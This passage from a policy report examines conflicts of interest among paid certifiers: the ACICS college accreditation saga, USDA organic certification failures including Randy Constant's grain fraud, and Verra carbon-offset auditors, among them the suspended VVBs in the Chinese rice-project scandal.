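- In February 2017 five ACICS evaluators spent two days there and found 16 failures to meet its standards. One was that its supposed distance courses were closer to independent study.
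- ACICS put off a decision twice and asked for more evidence. In December 2017 it accredited the university for two years, while acknowledging that some problems remained.
- In October 2019 another team visited. It reported seeing classes and talking to students, of whom there were now about 70, and it found 28 failures.
- In December 2019 ACICS ordered the university to show why it should not lose its accreditation, with an answer due the following April.

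In early 2020 a USA Today reporter went to the campus twice and found it closed. The reporter contacted ACICS, which made an unannounced visit on 8 February. The campus looked abandoned, and the university gave up its accreditation the same day. The newspaper published its story a week later.

Student Defense (2022), an advocacy group, said ACICS had "accredited a school that didn't even exist". That description better fits the Missouri commission that accredited an invented business college, since ACICS's evaluators twice wrote long lists of faults at Reagan National. But ACICS accredited the university before it had fixed those faults, and evaluators found more at the next visit. ACICS replied that it gave new applicants time to improve, as other recognised accreditors do. It also pointed out that the university had not told it of the closure, and that no rule required accreditors to check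 between scheduled reviews whether a college was still open. Reagan National never received federal student aid, so taxpayers lost nothing there. The case damaged ACICS because a reporter had learned something about the university that ACICS had not.

Virginia International University is a better test because it comes close to a back-check. An ACICS team visited in January 2018, and ACICS renewed the university's accreditation in August. The same month, auditors from Virginia's higher education council visited and found serious weaknesses in its online teaching, including academic rigour and contact between students and staff. The department found that the section on online teaching in ACICS's report was mostly a checklist, with comments on things such as login procedures. ACICS pointed to ten faults that its own team had found, and argued that the state had used different standards. Some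 differences were to be expected for that reason, but the eight months between the visits are too short to explain a difference that large, and ACICS's omissions favoured the university.

### The second removal

The department's staff had opened inquiries into ACICS in 2019 and 2020, while DeVos was still in office. In January 2021 they recommended withdrawing its recognition, and the advisory committee agreed in March. On 2 June a senior official found 12 failures across seven criteria, which covered matters such as staffing, site visits and monitoring.

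When ACICS lost its recognition the second time, conflict of interest was not among the criteria it failed, though it had been one of the two it failed in 2018. On the department's findings, ACICS lost its recognition this time because it did its job badly. That does not rule out capture, because ACICS could satisfy the rule on conflicts and still depend on its members for money. It does suggest that regulators find it easier to prove that an accreditor did poor work than to prove why.

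Deputy Secretary Cindy Marten upheld the decision on 19 August 2022. According to Ferguson (2022), she wrote that ACICS's continuing failure to meet one criterion was enough to justify it. Inside Higher Ed reported that the colleges again had 18 months to find another accreditor, but this time could enrol new students only if those students could finish within that period.

ACICS had accredited 237 colleges with 361,000 students in 2016, according to the department's announcement, reprinted in India Education Diary's *U.S. Department of Education Terminates Federal Recognition of ACICS*. By August 2022 it accredited 27, with 3,800 students, Ferguson reported, so removal could strand almost 99 per cent fewer students. Many colleges had left after the first removal and did not return when DeVos reversed it. In September, nearly six years after the department first decided to remove its recognition,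 ACICS (2022) announced that it would dissolve and not appeal, while maintaining that it had been in "substantial compliance" with any reasonable reading of the criteria.

### Were the decisions political?

ACICS's defenders saw the 2016 decision as the work of an Obama administration hostile to for-profit colleges. Lloyd called the administration "vengeful" in *Obama admin's witch hunt threatens 320,000 students' success*. There is some support for this view in a report by the department's Office of Inspector General. Accreditation staff felt under pressure from King's officials, described their involvement as unprecedented, and thought the extra questions amounted to piling on.

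Critics of the restoration made a similar charge against DeVos. PBS linked the decision to the Trump administration's generally favourable view of for-profit colleges. Members of the U.S. Senate (2018) objected in a letter to DeVos that Jones had a long career as a lobbyist and consultant for such colleges. The Inspector General found that the department had followed its ethics rules, and that the evidence Jones cited supported her conclusions on the six criteria it examined. It also warned that the outcome had depended on a single reviewer's reading of the evidence.

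Both administrations took procedural shortcuts, and each time the shortcut helped the side that the administration's critics expected it to favour. The career staff's view is more informative because it did not change with the party in power. They recommended against ACICS in 2016, in their 2018 draft and in 2021. The head of the accreditation staff told the Inspector General that the staff would have reached the same conclusion in 2016 without the officials' questions. Rushing therefore gained King's officials nothing and gave ACICS the grounds on which it won in court.

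### New accreditors and easier switching

The rule that the department finalised in October 2026 largely follows an executive order on accreditation that President Trump signed in April 2025. It eases the way for new accreditors and requires accreditors to consider colleges' policies on academic freedom and intellectual diversity. Spitalniak reported that it also bars them from enforcing what the administration defines as illegal diversity requirements. The rule lets colleges switch accreditors, according to *Colleges Can Now Fire Their Accreditor. Watch the Transfer Rule* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter that welcomes the change.

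Public university systems in Georgia, North Carolina, Texas and other states plan to move to a new accreditor, the Commission for Public Higher Education, backed by Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis (Henderson, 2026, *College Accreditation Rule Finalized*).

Nicholas Kent, the department's top higher education official, defends the rule as a way to increase competition among accreditors, which he said "have effectively served as a cartel to protect their interests" (Blake, 2026, *Trump Finalizes Accreditation Overhaul, Raising Concerns of Politicized Oversight*). The ACICS case lends his argument some support. If colleges can move quickly to another sound accreditor, removing a bad one strands fewer students, and the department has less reason to hesitate.

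But a college can also switch to escape an accreditor that is about to punish it, and accreditors competing for members have a reason to be lenient, as inspectors in some other markets have been. Dozens of higher education groups told the department that the rule could lower the bar for new accreditors and weaken peer review. The department received more than 7,000 comments on its draft and made no substantive changes. Earlier in the year, all but two members of a negotiating committee had voted for the proposal, according to the American Council on Education (2026). The two who abstained represented students and veterans, whom federal recognition of accreditors is meant to protect.

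Critics also fear that accreditors will come to serve the government that recognises them. In a 2023 campaign speech, Trump promised to take universities back from the "radical left", and Turner (2026), in *Trump proposed a 'secret weapon' to police colleges*, presents the new rule as a way to do so. Negus (2026), in *Rewriting the Rules of Accreditation*, sympathises with the administration's aims but warns that a future Democratic administration could use the same powers for its own aims.

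How much certifier shopping follows will depend partly on how closely accreditors examine an applicant's past. ACICS's rules required it to take account of other accreditors' refusals. In 2016 it was considering an application from a university called SDUIS. At the time, another accreditor was taking action against an English-language centre that department staff regarded as part of the university. ACICS accepted the university's own documents as evidence that the two were separate and did not investigate further. It later said that the application never got past the preliminary stage and that it would have checked before going on.

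## Organic food: private certifiers paid by the farms they inspect

Most food sold as organic in the United States needs a certificate from a certifier that the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has accredited. Congress set up this system in the Organic Foods Production Act of 1990, and USDA had it fully running by 2002. Until then the rules varied from state to state, and a farmer in Iowa could qualify as organic by signing an affidavit.

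USDA has more control over organic certifiers than the Department of Education has over college accreditors, because it both writes the standards and judges the bodies that apply them. Its National Organic Program accredits more than 80 certifiers, which cover over 37,000 farms and businesses around the world, according to USDA's *Organic Enforcement*. Most are private companies or non-profit groups, and some are state agriculture departments. Each client pays its certifier, which inspects it at least once a year and can suspend or revoke its certificate.

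### Fees the Act allows and payments it forbids

The Act has a conflict-of-interest clause, now part of the U.S. Code. A certifier may not:

- inspect a business in which it or an employee has, or has had, a commercial interest, including consultancy;
- accept payments, gifts or favours from a business it inspects, "other than prescribed fees";
- sell advice on organic methods outside those fees.

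The clause covers the bribes and side contracts in Strausz's definition of capture, but it still allows the ordinary fee. Laufer, who wrote a book on organic fraud, described the result in MPR News' *Can you trust that organic label on imported food?* (2014). Certifiers compete, so a farm that finds an inspection too harsh can hire a different certifier. Laufer was convinced that fraud was common but found little evidence of it in researching the book.

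OrganicEye, a watchdog group, argues that large certifiers also take forbidden payments. It filed a complaint with USDA against California Certified Organic Farmers (CCOF), which describes itself as the country's largest certifier. The complaint listed $317,200 in donations and advertising from three big clients between 2018 and 2023, according to *OrganicEye files Legal Complaint Against CCOF, the Nation’s Largest Organic Certifier* (2024) in the trade newsletter Organic Insider. CCOF calls the group's claims false and says that USDA and its Inspector General investigated the complaint about CCOF's structure and closed it. USDA also dismissed complaints against two other large certifiers, Oregon Tilth and Florida Organic Growers, finding "no apparent violations", according to an article on the blog purpelligh.

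Even if OrganicEye's figures are right, the disputed payments come to only about $53,000 a year, while CCOF's certification arm took in $17.7 million in 2021. If money sways a certifier, nearly all of it comes from fees that the Act permits.

### USDA's record against certifiers

USDA revoked a certifier's accreditation for the first time in July 2006. The certifier, American Food Safety Institute International in Wisconsin, had about 30 clients, according to New Hope Network's *Organic certifier's accreditation revoked* (2008). Restaurant Business reported that USDA cited seven serious violations. The certifier's president, Karl Kolb, consulted for businesses it certified, and the certifier had not fully disclosed its conflicts of interest when it applied for accreditation. It had also certified an operation that used seeds treated with prohibited substances. Kolb said the certifier had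 been "fully compliant". Because of the conflicts, USDA ordered it to send eight clients to another certifier and pay the full cost of recertifying them.

Two years later USDA published results from its first round of five-year audits. It renewed 14 certifiers and told 14 others, ten American and four foreign, to correct faults and pass a second audit within a year, according to The Organic & Non-GMO Report's *Did USDA audits on organic certifiers find fraud or simple mistakes?*. Another 20 were still under review. Many of the faults were gaps in paperwork. USDA also cited two certifiers, in Ohio and Minnesota, for demanding more of farmers than the federal rules did. Uniform rules protect farmers from arbitrary demands but limit how strict a certifier can be.

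The next two revocations were for poor work. In December 2008 California Crop Improvement Association lost its accreditation after correcting only four of ten deficiencies in a year, according to Cornucopia Institute's *USDA Pulls Plug on Organic Certification Agent*. Among other things, it lacked staff who knew enough about livestock. In September 2010 California Organic Farmers Association, with about 50 clients, lost its accreditation after leaving ten of a dozen faults uncorrected, according to Food Safety News' *Growth of USDA Organic Not Without Speed Bumps* (2010). USDA had decided to revoke the accreditation the previous October, but the certifier appealed and then dropped the appeal.

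USDA could prove the conflict of interest in the 2006 case because consulting contracts leave records. As with ACICS, leniency towards a paying client is harder to prove than poor work.

### Control Union's Turkey office

USDA suspended the Izmir, Turkey, office of the Dutch firm Control Union Certifications from 9 May 2019 to 9 June 2020. Auditors had found faults at the office in July 2017, and when they audited the firm again in autumn 2018, they found "a continued lack of knowledge" of the US rules, according to USDA's *Notice of Suspension of Accreditation* (2019). USDA ordered the office to stop certifying in Turkey and 11 other countries, including Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan. The office could apply for reinstatement and the rest of Control Union kept its accreditation, though some in the trade called the suspension a revocation.

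The European Commission had already withdrawn its approval of Control Union for Turkey, Russia, Kazakhstan, Moldova and the United Arab Emirates after investigating suspect shipments. Cornucopia Institute's *Cornucopia’s Investigative Findings on Import Fraud Confirmed* (2019) quotes the Commission's reason, that the firm "did not provide timely and conclusive answers". USDA has said that it cannot suspend a certifier solely because a foreign government has done so and must finish its own review.

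The office's clients could ship grain to America during the nearly two years between the first audit and the suspension. Two days before the suspension, USDA told customs officers that a cargo certified by Control Union was not fraudulent, according to farmers quoted by The Organic & Non-GMO Report. The cargo may have been genuine, but the audits gave USDA good reason to inspect it.

The suspension affected about 200 businesses, according to organic-market.info's *USA suspends Control Union of Turkish Office*. Koory (2019) reported in *Revocation of accreditation of the Control Union Certifications Turkey office marks progress* that they included most of the large grain exporters around the Black Sea, among them Tiryaki and its subsidiary Diasub. Both had held certificates from another firm, Ecocert. They surrendered those certificates and soon appeared to hold new ones from Control Union,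 according to Cornucopia Institute's *They’re Back … The 10,000 Pound Gorilla in “Organic” Imports* (2018). That looks like certifier shopping, although companies also change certifiers for ordinary reasons.

Losing a certifier is much less disruptive for a farm than losing ACICS was for its colleges. A farm has 60 days to apply to a new certifier and keeps its organic status while the new one decides, according to USDA's *Oversight Update*. The farm pays for recertification, but a federal programme refunds part of the cost. Control Union's Turkish clients could even apply to another Control Union office.

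These rules are fair to honest farms, but they let a farm that should never have been certified keep selling its crops as organic. A certifier that contests its suspension keeps its accreditation through the appeal and any hearing before a judge. Bolicert, a Bolivian certifier, appears in USDA's list of enforcement decisions in October 2016, but it did not accept a suspension until September 2018.

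### Randy Constant's grain

Ian Parker described the largest known fraud in American organic farming in a 2021 New Yorker article, reposted by Farming Portal as *The Great Organic-Food Fraud*. Randy Constant, a seed salesman from Chillicothe, Missouri, sold ordinary corn and soybeans as organic. He admitted to at least $142,433,475 in grain sales between 2010 and 2017, the vast majority of them fraudulent, according to *Owner of Northeast Iowa Organic Grain Brokerage Pleads Guilty to Fraudulent Sales* from the U.S. Attorney's Office. In August 2019 a judge sentenced him to ten years and two months in prison.

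In 2001 Constant and Glen Borgerding, an agronomist, founded Organic Land Management, which got farms certified and marketed their crops for a share of the profits. One certificate covered about a dozen farms in five states. A certificate lasts a year no matter how much the farm sells, and USDA did not require it to state the acreage. Constant could therefore buy ordinary grain and sell it as if it came from his certified fields. One supplier, John Heinecke, loaded the grain into railcars at a disused siding. A load worth $25,000 when it left was often worth $50,000 once Constant called it organic.

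The partners chose Quality Assurance International (QAI), a San Diego firm that mainly certified food processors, though it was not the cheapest option. Borgerding told Parker that QAI's reputation for not nitpicking was part of the appeal, and that its inspectors seemed unfamiliar with Midwestern farming. QAI replied that its inspectors understand agriculture in their regions. Parker found no evidence that Borgerding did anything wrong. Borgerding had wanted an easier certifier for ordinary reasons, and his partner benefited from the choice.

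Two buyers caught Constant before any certifier did. In 2001 Clarkson Grain tested his soybeans and found that they were genetically modified, which organic crops cannot be. It turned his trucks away for about a week and later cancelled the contract. In 2006 another buyer, Duane Bushman, became suspicious when Constant ran out of corn and Constant then found five more railcars of it. Bushman called Borgerding, and the two realised that Bushman had bought far more corn than the company's 1,500 acres in Missouri could grow.

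The certifiers had several chances to find out:

- **QAI** held Organic Land Management's certificate. In 2007 Borgerding, who had just left the company, suggested that it inspect Constant without warning. Parker found little evidence that closer scrutiny followed. QAI suspended the certificate in the autumn of 2015, more than a year after a criminal investigation had begun.
- **OneCert** certified a grain company that bought a truckload of Constant's soybeans in 2012. The load tested as entirely genetically modified, and OneCert complained to USDA on its client's behalf. Constant was not its client, so it could do little more than pass the matter on.
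- **MOSA**, a Wisconsin certifier, gave Constant a new certificate in his own name after QAI's suspension. Its accreditation manager said that Constant never mentioned the suspension. Since the earlier certificate was in the company's name, a search for Constant's own name might not have turned it up.

USDA phoned the grain company once about OneCert's complaint. Sam Welsch, OneCert's founder, pressed officials about it for the next six years. In 2014 a grain trader sent a second complaint, describing almost exactly how the fraud worked. An official closed it a few weeks later, writing that the investigation "did not find any apparent violations". Miles McEvoy, who ran the organic programme at the time, told Parker that the programme was short of resources and had a backlog, but could not explain the reply. USDA reportedly used nearly the same phrase to dismiss OrganicEye's complaints, so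 those dismissals are weak evidence that the complaints were unfounded.

A prosecutor told The Kansas City Star that the criminal investigation began when a competitor noticed that Constant was selling too much grain too cheaply (Salina Post, 2020).

An inspector could have used simple arithmetic to check whether Constant's certified land could grow all the corn he sold as organic. In 2016 he sold 1.8 million bushels and controlled about 3,000 acres certified for corn or soybeans. Even if he had planted all of them with corn, he would have needed 600 bushels from each acre, when a plausible yield is about 130. But he sold the grain through a separate brokerage, Jericho Solutions, so an inspector who looked only at the farms' records could have missed most of the sales.

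Inspectors also looked at very little. Chris Barnier, who kept Organic Land Management's records and later became an inspector, said that staying on a farm for more than a couple of hours could feel like a provocation. A grain trader told Parker that inspectors looked at three of the thousands of transactions the business handled each year.

QAI's handling of the 2007 warning is the strongest evidence of capture, but Parker's account does not show that QAI knew the grain was not organic. Fees cannot fully explain the inaction either, because USDA, which Constant did not pay, received more detailed warnings and also failed to act on them.

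### The Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule

Congress ordered tougher oversight in 2018, and USDA issued its Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule in January 2023. Businesses had until March 2024 to comply. Several of the changes summarised in USDA Office of Inspector General's *National Organic Program* (2023) would have made Constant's fraud harder:

- Many brokers, traders and importers that used to operate without certification now need it.
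- At each annual inspection, certifiers must do a mass-balance audit, which compares the quantity of organic goods a business sells with what it grew or bought.
- Certifiers must trace products back to the previous certified business.
- Certifiers must inspect at least 5 per cent of their clients without warning each year.

Every organic import also needs an electronic certificate. Under this rule, Jericho Solutions would probably have needed its own certifier, which would have had to ask where all that corn came from. To get an honest answer, that certifier might still have needed help from the one that inspected Constant's farms. The Organic Trade Association, the industry's lobby group, replied to Parker in *Just the Facts, Please*. It accepted that matching sales to acreage was a "legitimate soft spot" and said that inspectors should have been doing mass-balance audits before the rule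 required them.

Early results are hard to interpret. Jennifer Tucker, the head of the organic programme, said that up to 95 per cent of import certificates were now valid (The Organic & Non-GMO Report, *Organic farmers, certifiers express concerns about USDA Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule*). That helps against forged or missing papers, but Constant sold grain falsely labelled organic for years under a genuine certificate. Between January and June 2026, USDA and customs officers blocked more than 417 tonnes of imports worth over $8.3 million (USDA newsletter, reprinted as The Gilmer Mirror's *Organic Insider*, 2026). By comparison, Constant sold about 46,000 tonnes of corn in 2016. The blocked total could be small because fraud has fallen, or because most of it still gets through.

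USDA also sends its own staff to audit farms that certifiers have already approved, which is the closest it comes to a back-check. It recently did this in Australia and Uruguay, which together sold the United States $828 million of organic beef in 2025. The auditors found that the Australian farms and slaughterhouses generally complied and that Uruguay had no major violations, but they found weaknesses in the certifiers' oversight in both countries. These visits test certifiers better than file reviews do, but they depend on USDA having the staff. The National Organic Coalition's *Nimble, Determined, and Community Oriented* (2025) reports that a coalition of organic groups sent USDA a letter in 2025 from 1,397 farms, businesses and organisations urging it to preserve the programme's staffing.

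USDA's accreditation work now also gets a yearly outside review. Under the Act, USDA should consider a peer review panel's report when it decides whether to accredit a certifier, but in 2008 critics were still asking it to set up a panel. In 2025 USDA hired the ANSI National Accreditation Board, which found that staff followed the programme's own procedures and the international standard for accreditors, according to USDA's *National Organic Program Response to 2025 Peer Review*. Here too, the body under review hires the reviewer. USDA would also have learned little about Constant from a check on procedure, since following procedure did not expose him.

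### Farms certified as a group

Certifiers do not visit every certified organic farm. Small growers, many of them in poorer countries, can form a group and share one certificate. The group's own inspectors check its members, and the certifier checks a sample of the farms.

The 2023 rule set the minimum size of that sample at 1.4 times the square root of the number of members or 2 per cent of them, whichever is higher. Daily Intake calculates that this means 10 visits for a group of 50, 14 for a group of 100 and 31 for a group of 500. The 2 per cent figure is higher only for groups of more than 4,900 members.

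If 10 members of a 500-farm group use banned chemicals and the certifier randomly picks the 31 farms it visits, it has a slightly better than even chance of visiting none of the 10. The system therefore depends heavily on inspectors who work for the group, which needs the certificate. This goes further than the client-pays model, because the client also does most of the inspecting.

Pratum Farm, an Oregon hazelnut grower, sued USDA over the rule in October 2023. The farm argued in its complaint that the Act requires a certifier to inspect every certified farm each year, so USDA could not allow "spot checks" of a few. Its owners also objected to competing with mostly foreign farms that were not inspected every year, according to Food Safety News' *Organic grower group certification upheld by Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals* (2025).

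Supporters reply that small farmers could not afford or arrange separate certification. Mapusua (2024), the president of the international organic federation IFOAM, said the federation was "extremely concerned" about the lawsuit. Requiring a yearly visit from a certifier would probably push many small farms, including honest ones, out of the organic market.

A district court held in 2024 that Pratum Farm had no standing to sue because it had not shown that the rule harmed its business. Center for Food Safety's *Victory! Federal Court Shuts Down Challenge to Core Organic "Grower Group" Standards* (2025) reported that an appeals court agreed in July 2025. Neither court decided whether the rule is consistent with the Act, so another farm that could show harm might bring the same case.

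USDA sometimes finds weaknesses in grower groups' internal checks. In August 2025 a banana producer in Ecuador, Corporacion Agricola Banagreen, agreed to improve its members' records, according to USDA's *Settlement Agreements 2025* (2025). It also agreed to tell its certifier within three business days when it punished a grower over banned residues. This notice matters because the certifier may have no other way to learn about violations by growers it did not visit.

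### Do some certifiers go easier than others?

The Organic Trade Association argues that certifiers answer to the whole industry rather than to any one farm. It says losing a client is disappointing, but falsely certifying one is "the surest way to find oneself out of business". Certifiers did revoke nine certificates and suspend close to 150 in roughly the first nine months of 2010, Food Safety News reported, though some suspensions were for faults such as late paperwork or unpaid fees.

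The Constant case is a problem for the argument about reputation. QAI had certified Constant's company for years, but in 2021, after his conviction, Parker wrote that QAI's name was still on "every other box" of American organic cookies and cornflakes. Shoppers can hardly punish a certifier they have not heard of, and Constant's indictment had not prompted the certifiers, traders or retailers who handled his grain to tell shoppers that they might have bought it.

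The trade association also points to laboratory tests. Certifiers must test samples from at least 5 per cent of their clients each year. If a prohibited pesticide reaches 5 per cent of the level that the Environmental Protection Agency tolerates in ordinary food, the product cannot be sold as organic. However, a pesticide test cannot detect synthetic fertiliser. The corn that Heinecke sold to Constant would have passed a test for genetic modification because it was not genetically modified, although Heinecke grew it with fertiliser and herbicides.

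Nor would comparing certifiers' test results easily show which ones are strict, since some may test riskier clients than others do.

Certifiers disagree about hydroponics, or growing plants without soil. The Maine Organic Farmers and Gardeners Association refuses to certify it, according to *The USDA and Corrupt Organic Certifiers Are Betraying Farmers and Consumers*, a Common Dreams article by OrganicEye's director. CCOF accepts it, though it says that fewer than five of its clients use water-based systems. CCOF argues that certifiers enforce federal standards rather than set them, and USDA has long allowed hydroponic farms to be certified organic. A grower refused by one certifier can therefore go to another that accepts hydroponics, and neither certifier is breaking the rules. USDA could end this kind of shopping by setting one rule on hydroponics for all certifiers.

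USDA has done more to stop clients from escaping a certifier that has found faults. In 2025 Alpha Commodities, a soybean business in Togo, moved to a new certifier before resolving the faults its old one had found. Its settlement with USDA required it to give the new certifier documents showing that it had resolved them. Nature's Distribution, a Utah company, agreed that applying to a new certifier would not excuse it from answering its current one. Constant had left his suspension off his application.

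## Carbon offsets: auditors hired by project developers

A carbon credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas, that a project has removed from the atmosphere or kept out of it. Companies buy credits to offset their own emissions. An organic inspector can walk through the fields, but an auditor of carbon projects often has to judge what would have happened without the project, such as whether a forest would have been felled.

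The cases in this section come from the voluntary carbon market, where companies buy credits by choice and private bodies write the rules. Some governments run separate markets in which they cap emissions by law and companies trade permits.

### How a project earns credits

Ostfeld (2025), in *Offsetting Accountability*, a report for the anti-corruption group Transparency International U.S., sets out the steps:

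1. A developer plans a project and chooses a methodology, an approved set of rules for calculating how many credits that kind of project earns. The plan includes a baseline, which is a forecast of what would happen without the money from credits.
2. A validation and verification body (VVB), as this market calls an auditor, checks the plan against the rules.
3. The developer runs the project and reports how far it has cut emissions.
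4. A VVB, which can be the one that approved the plan, checks the report.
5. A registry issues the credits, and the developer sells or uses them. A company that counts a credit against its own emissions "retires" it, so that nobody can use it again.

The largest registry is Verra, a non-profit in Washington, D.C., which certified the projects behind 64 per cent of the credits that companies retired in 2024. The World Economic Forum, the Climate Group and a business association for emissions trading set up Verra's main standard in 2005.

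The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as a farm does its certifier. Each auditor also needs accreditation from a national accreditor and approval from Verra, which writes the rules, reviews the audit reports and issues the credits. Verra charges a fee for each credit it issues, so it loses income when it refuses credits. Those fees brought in $23 million in 2023, nearly 80 per cent of its revenue.

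Buyers do not always press for strictness either. A company that buys credits to call its product carbon neutral may be content with any credit its customers accept, whereas someone who buys organic carrots wants them to be organic. Cynthia Giles, a former senior official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, told Mongabay, an environmental news site, that developers, auditors, registries and buyers all benefit when there are more credits. But buyers risk embarrassment if a project turns out to be a sham, so some have reason to check.

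### Two guesses about the same forest

Suppose a developer protects a forest of 10,000 hectares, where clearing one hectare releases 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Over ten years, people clear 200 hectares despite the project. The number of credits depends on how much they would have cleared without it:

| | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast clearing without the project | 300 hectares | 1,000 hectares |
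| Actual clearing | 200 hectares | 200 hectares |
| Forest saved | 100 hectares | 800 hectares |
| Credits | 50,000 | 400,000 |

The high forecast is a little over three times the low one but yields eight times as many credits, because credits are based on the gap between the forecast and the actual clearing. Both forecasts could be defensible. The low one might rest on the forest's own history and the high one on a nearby district where a new road has opened. If people would have cleared only 200 hectares anyway, the project saved nothing and all its credits are worthless. A VVB can check the actual clearing against satellite images, but it cannot observe how much forest people would have cleared without the project.

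The number of credits a project is expected to earn can depend heavily on the methodology used. The developer of the Kariba project in Zimbabwe, one of the world's largest offset projects, first expected about 52 million credits. Under one of Verra's approved forest methodologies, the estimate rose to nearly 200 million. Verra's rules did not require a new baseline for ten years, even after the developer learned of serious problems. Ostfeld also cites a study of forest methodologies in which the same project could earn up to 14 times more credits under one than under another. Developers can often choose their methodology and registry, so they can shop for generous rules as well as a lenient auditor.

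The VVB also has to judge whether the project is additional, meaning that it would not have gone ahead without money from credits. It must also judge whether the savings will last and whether protecting one forest pushes loggers into another. Giles counted more than 100 judgments in a single audit. Verra tells developers to be conservative where they are uncertain, but researchers who examined four of its forest methodologies found that developers often used the flexibility to claim more credits.

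### The 95-project study

In 2025 Giles and Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, published a study of the auditors of 95 Verra projects. They chose projects already known to have overstated their credits. Verra had rejected or suspended some after certifying them, and peer-reviewed research had found that others significantly exaggerated their credits, according to Energy Connects' *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025). The projects protected forests, changed how farmers grew rice, or distributed cookstoves.

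VVBs had carried out 305 audits of these projects. Coglianese and Giles explain, in replies reprinted in REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor*, that 21 of the 33 VVBs approved by Verra had worked on at least one of these audits. They conclude that a few careless firms cannot explain the failures, which are consistent with a fault in a system that lets developers choose and pay their auditors. They point to auditors' fear of losing clients and to self-serving bias, the largely unconscious habit of reading ambiguous evidence in one's own favour. Forecasts leave plenty of room for this bias. They do not accuse individual auditors of dishonesty.

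Verra replied that the 95 projects made up less than 4 per cent of the 2,485 on its registry, and that four VVBs had done most of the faulty validations. It blamed some of the overstatement on alleged fraud by a cookstove developer and some on old forest methodologies that it was replacing. It also defended the client-pays model as normal in financial auditing and food safety, and asked who else would pay.

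The International Association of Validation and Verification Bodies, the auditors' trade body, accused Coglianese and Giles of "misrepresentation through selective sampling". The two replied that they had never presented the sample as typical and had wanted to know whether a few firms or many had audited the worst projects.

Coglianese and Giles picked projects that had already gone wrong, so their sample can't show how often audits fail. Verra's 4 per cent is not a failure rate either, since nobody in the study checked the other 2,390 projects.

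The count of 21 VVBs is weaker evidence than it looks. If 305 audits had gone to 33 equally busy firms at random, almost every firm would have appeared at least once. A firm can also appear after one mistake in years of careful work. The count does rule out one or two firms having passed all the bad projects. It is compatible with Verra's figure that four firms did most of the faulty validations, because the other 17 could have done the rest. To tell whether some firms are worse than others, researchers would need each firm's failures as a share of all its audits, including those of sound projects.

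The study also cannot show that payment by developers caused the failures, because developers paid for all the audits, leaving no comparison group. Experiments in other industries that change who pays the auditor give better evidence on that question.

Benedict Probst and colleagues reviewed 2,346 projects that had produced a fifth of all credits issued so far, and estimated that more than 84 per cent of those credits did not reflect real cuts in emissions, Mongabay reported. Verra rejects similar research on its forest projects. If Probst's estimate is even roughly right, auditors have approved a great many worthless credits, though they may often have been correctly applying a lax methodology. Probst said that fixing the audits would still leave many flawed methodologies in place.

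Verra told Mongabay that the study's sources did not identify auditing as the fundamental problem. But the researchers who examined Verra's forest methodologies blamed the worst over-crediting under the older rules on "poor implementation by developers and poor verification by auditors in practice", as Ostfeld quotes them.

Part of the dispute is about what an audit is for. Verra has said VVBs "ensure that a project's climate impacts are real and permanent". Under its programme guide, they have the narrower job of checking that a project follows the rules, and the trade body says the registry is responsible for the integrity of credits. A buyer who relies on Verra's description will expect more from the audit than the auditor has agreed to provide.

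The same gap appeared at the South Cardamom forest project in Cambodia, which held two extra Verra labels for social and environmental benefits. Human Rights Watch found that an audit dated the project's start to January 2015 but recorded no consultation with local communities until August 2017. One of the auditors told the group that the consultation's timing was outside the scope of its audit.

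### The rice projects in China

Bacteria in flooded rice paddies produce methane, and farmers can cut these emissions by up to half by draining their fields from time to time. In 2017 Hefei Luyu, an agricultural technology company, began a scheme to promote this in Anhui province. It worked with the consultancy Libra, now Search CO2, to sell the carbon credits. Shell was the authorised representative for ten of the projects from late 2021 and brokered their credits, according to Climate Home News' *How Shell greenwashed gas with sham Chinese carbon credits*, an investigation with the news outlet Dialogue Earth.

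Verra's methodology was only for small projects. Ostfeld reports that developers split large operations into dozens of nearly identical ones, each just under the limit, and that many won approval on the same day. Four VVBs passed 37 such projects across China. More than 200 others had applied by February 2023, when Verra stopped the 37 and began a review. A whistleblower had raised concerns about them, according to Carbon Pulse's *Verra suspends four VVBs involved in rice carbon over-crediting scandal* (2025).

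Verra rejected all 37 projects in August 2024 after a 17-month review. It found that the projects had overstated their areas, had wrongly qualified as small, and had not shown that they were additional or that the work had taken place. The auditors could not fully explain how they had independently checked the developers' claims.

The journalists' evidence suggests that some of the projects existed only on paper. Libra said that more than 16,000 farmers had joined one project in the city of Tongcheng. A farmer there had never heard of it, and said that the government had built the concrete irrigation channels in 2023, not by early 2018 as claimed in the project documents. According to the documents, local agricultural bureaus were the main managers of construction, but Tongcheng's bureau told Ecoptima, a risk-analysis firm, that it had no records of the scheme. The journalists interviewed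 only three farmers, but written denials from the offices that supposedly ran the work are harder to explain away.

A VVB could have checked for these faults without relying on a forecast, by asking the bureau the same question Ecoptima asked and by looking at the channels.

Verra told the four VVBs to explain why they had missed the problems and how they would prevent a repeat. It judged their answers inadequate and suspended them from auditing farming and forestry projects on 25 March 2025 (Verra, 2025). The four were China Classification Society Certification Company, China Quality Certification Center, CTI Certification and the German firm TÜV Nord Cert, whose suspension covered only projects in China. According to Ostfeld, Verra had never suspended an auditor before.

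The errors favoured the clients, and the firms gave Verra weak answers, so honest mistakes are a less likely explanation. A Chinese carbon trading expert told Dialogue Earth it was an open secret that auditors looked for ways to help projects qualify. This evidence suggests capture, though there are no public figures on how much of each firm's income came from these developers.

Later in 2025, after complaints from affected projects, Verra agreed to consider some applications that the suspended VVBs had audited. It required that the developer had applied before the suspension and that the audit team's leader had not worked on the rejected rice projects. As with ACICS's colleges, punishing the certifier had also hurt clients who might have done nothing wrong.

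CTI and TÜV Nord had also audited four Chinese tree-planting projects that Verra rejected after they had issued 4.42 million credits, according to REDD-Monitor's *Verra cancels four tree planting projects in China*. Verra had received a complaint that the projects' official authorisation might be forged, and the VVB could not confirm that it was genuine. By late April 2026 Verra had reinstated eight other Chinese projects after review and was still investigating 27, according to Carbon Pulse's *Verra reinstates eight Chinese carbon projects to registry, probes ongoing into others* (2026). Verra had reinstated another four by 11 June (Verra, 2026).

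### C-Quest Capital's cookstoves

Kenneth Newcombe, a former head of the World Bank's carbon finance unit, founded C-Quest Capital in 2008. The company installed efficient cookstoves in Africa, Asia and Central America and sold credits for the fuel that households saved. Newcombe also sat on Verra's board until the end of 2023.

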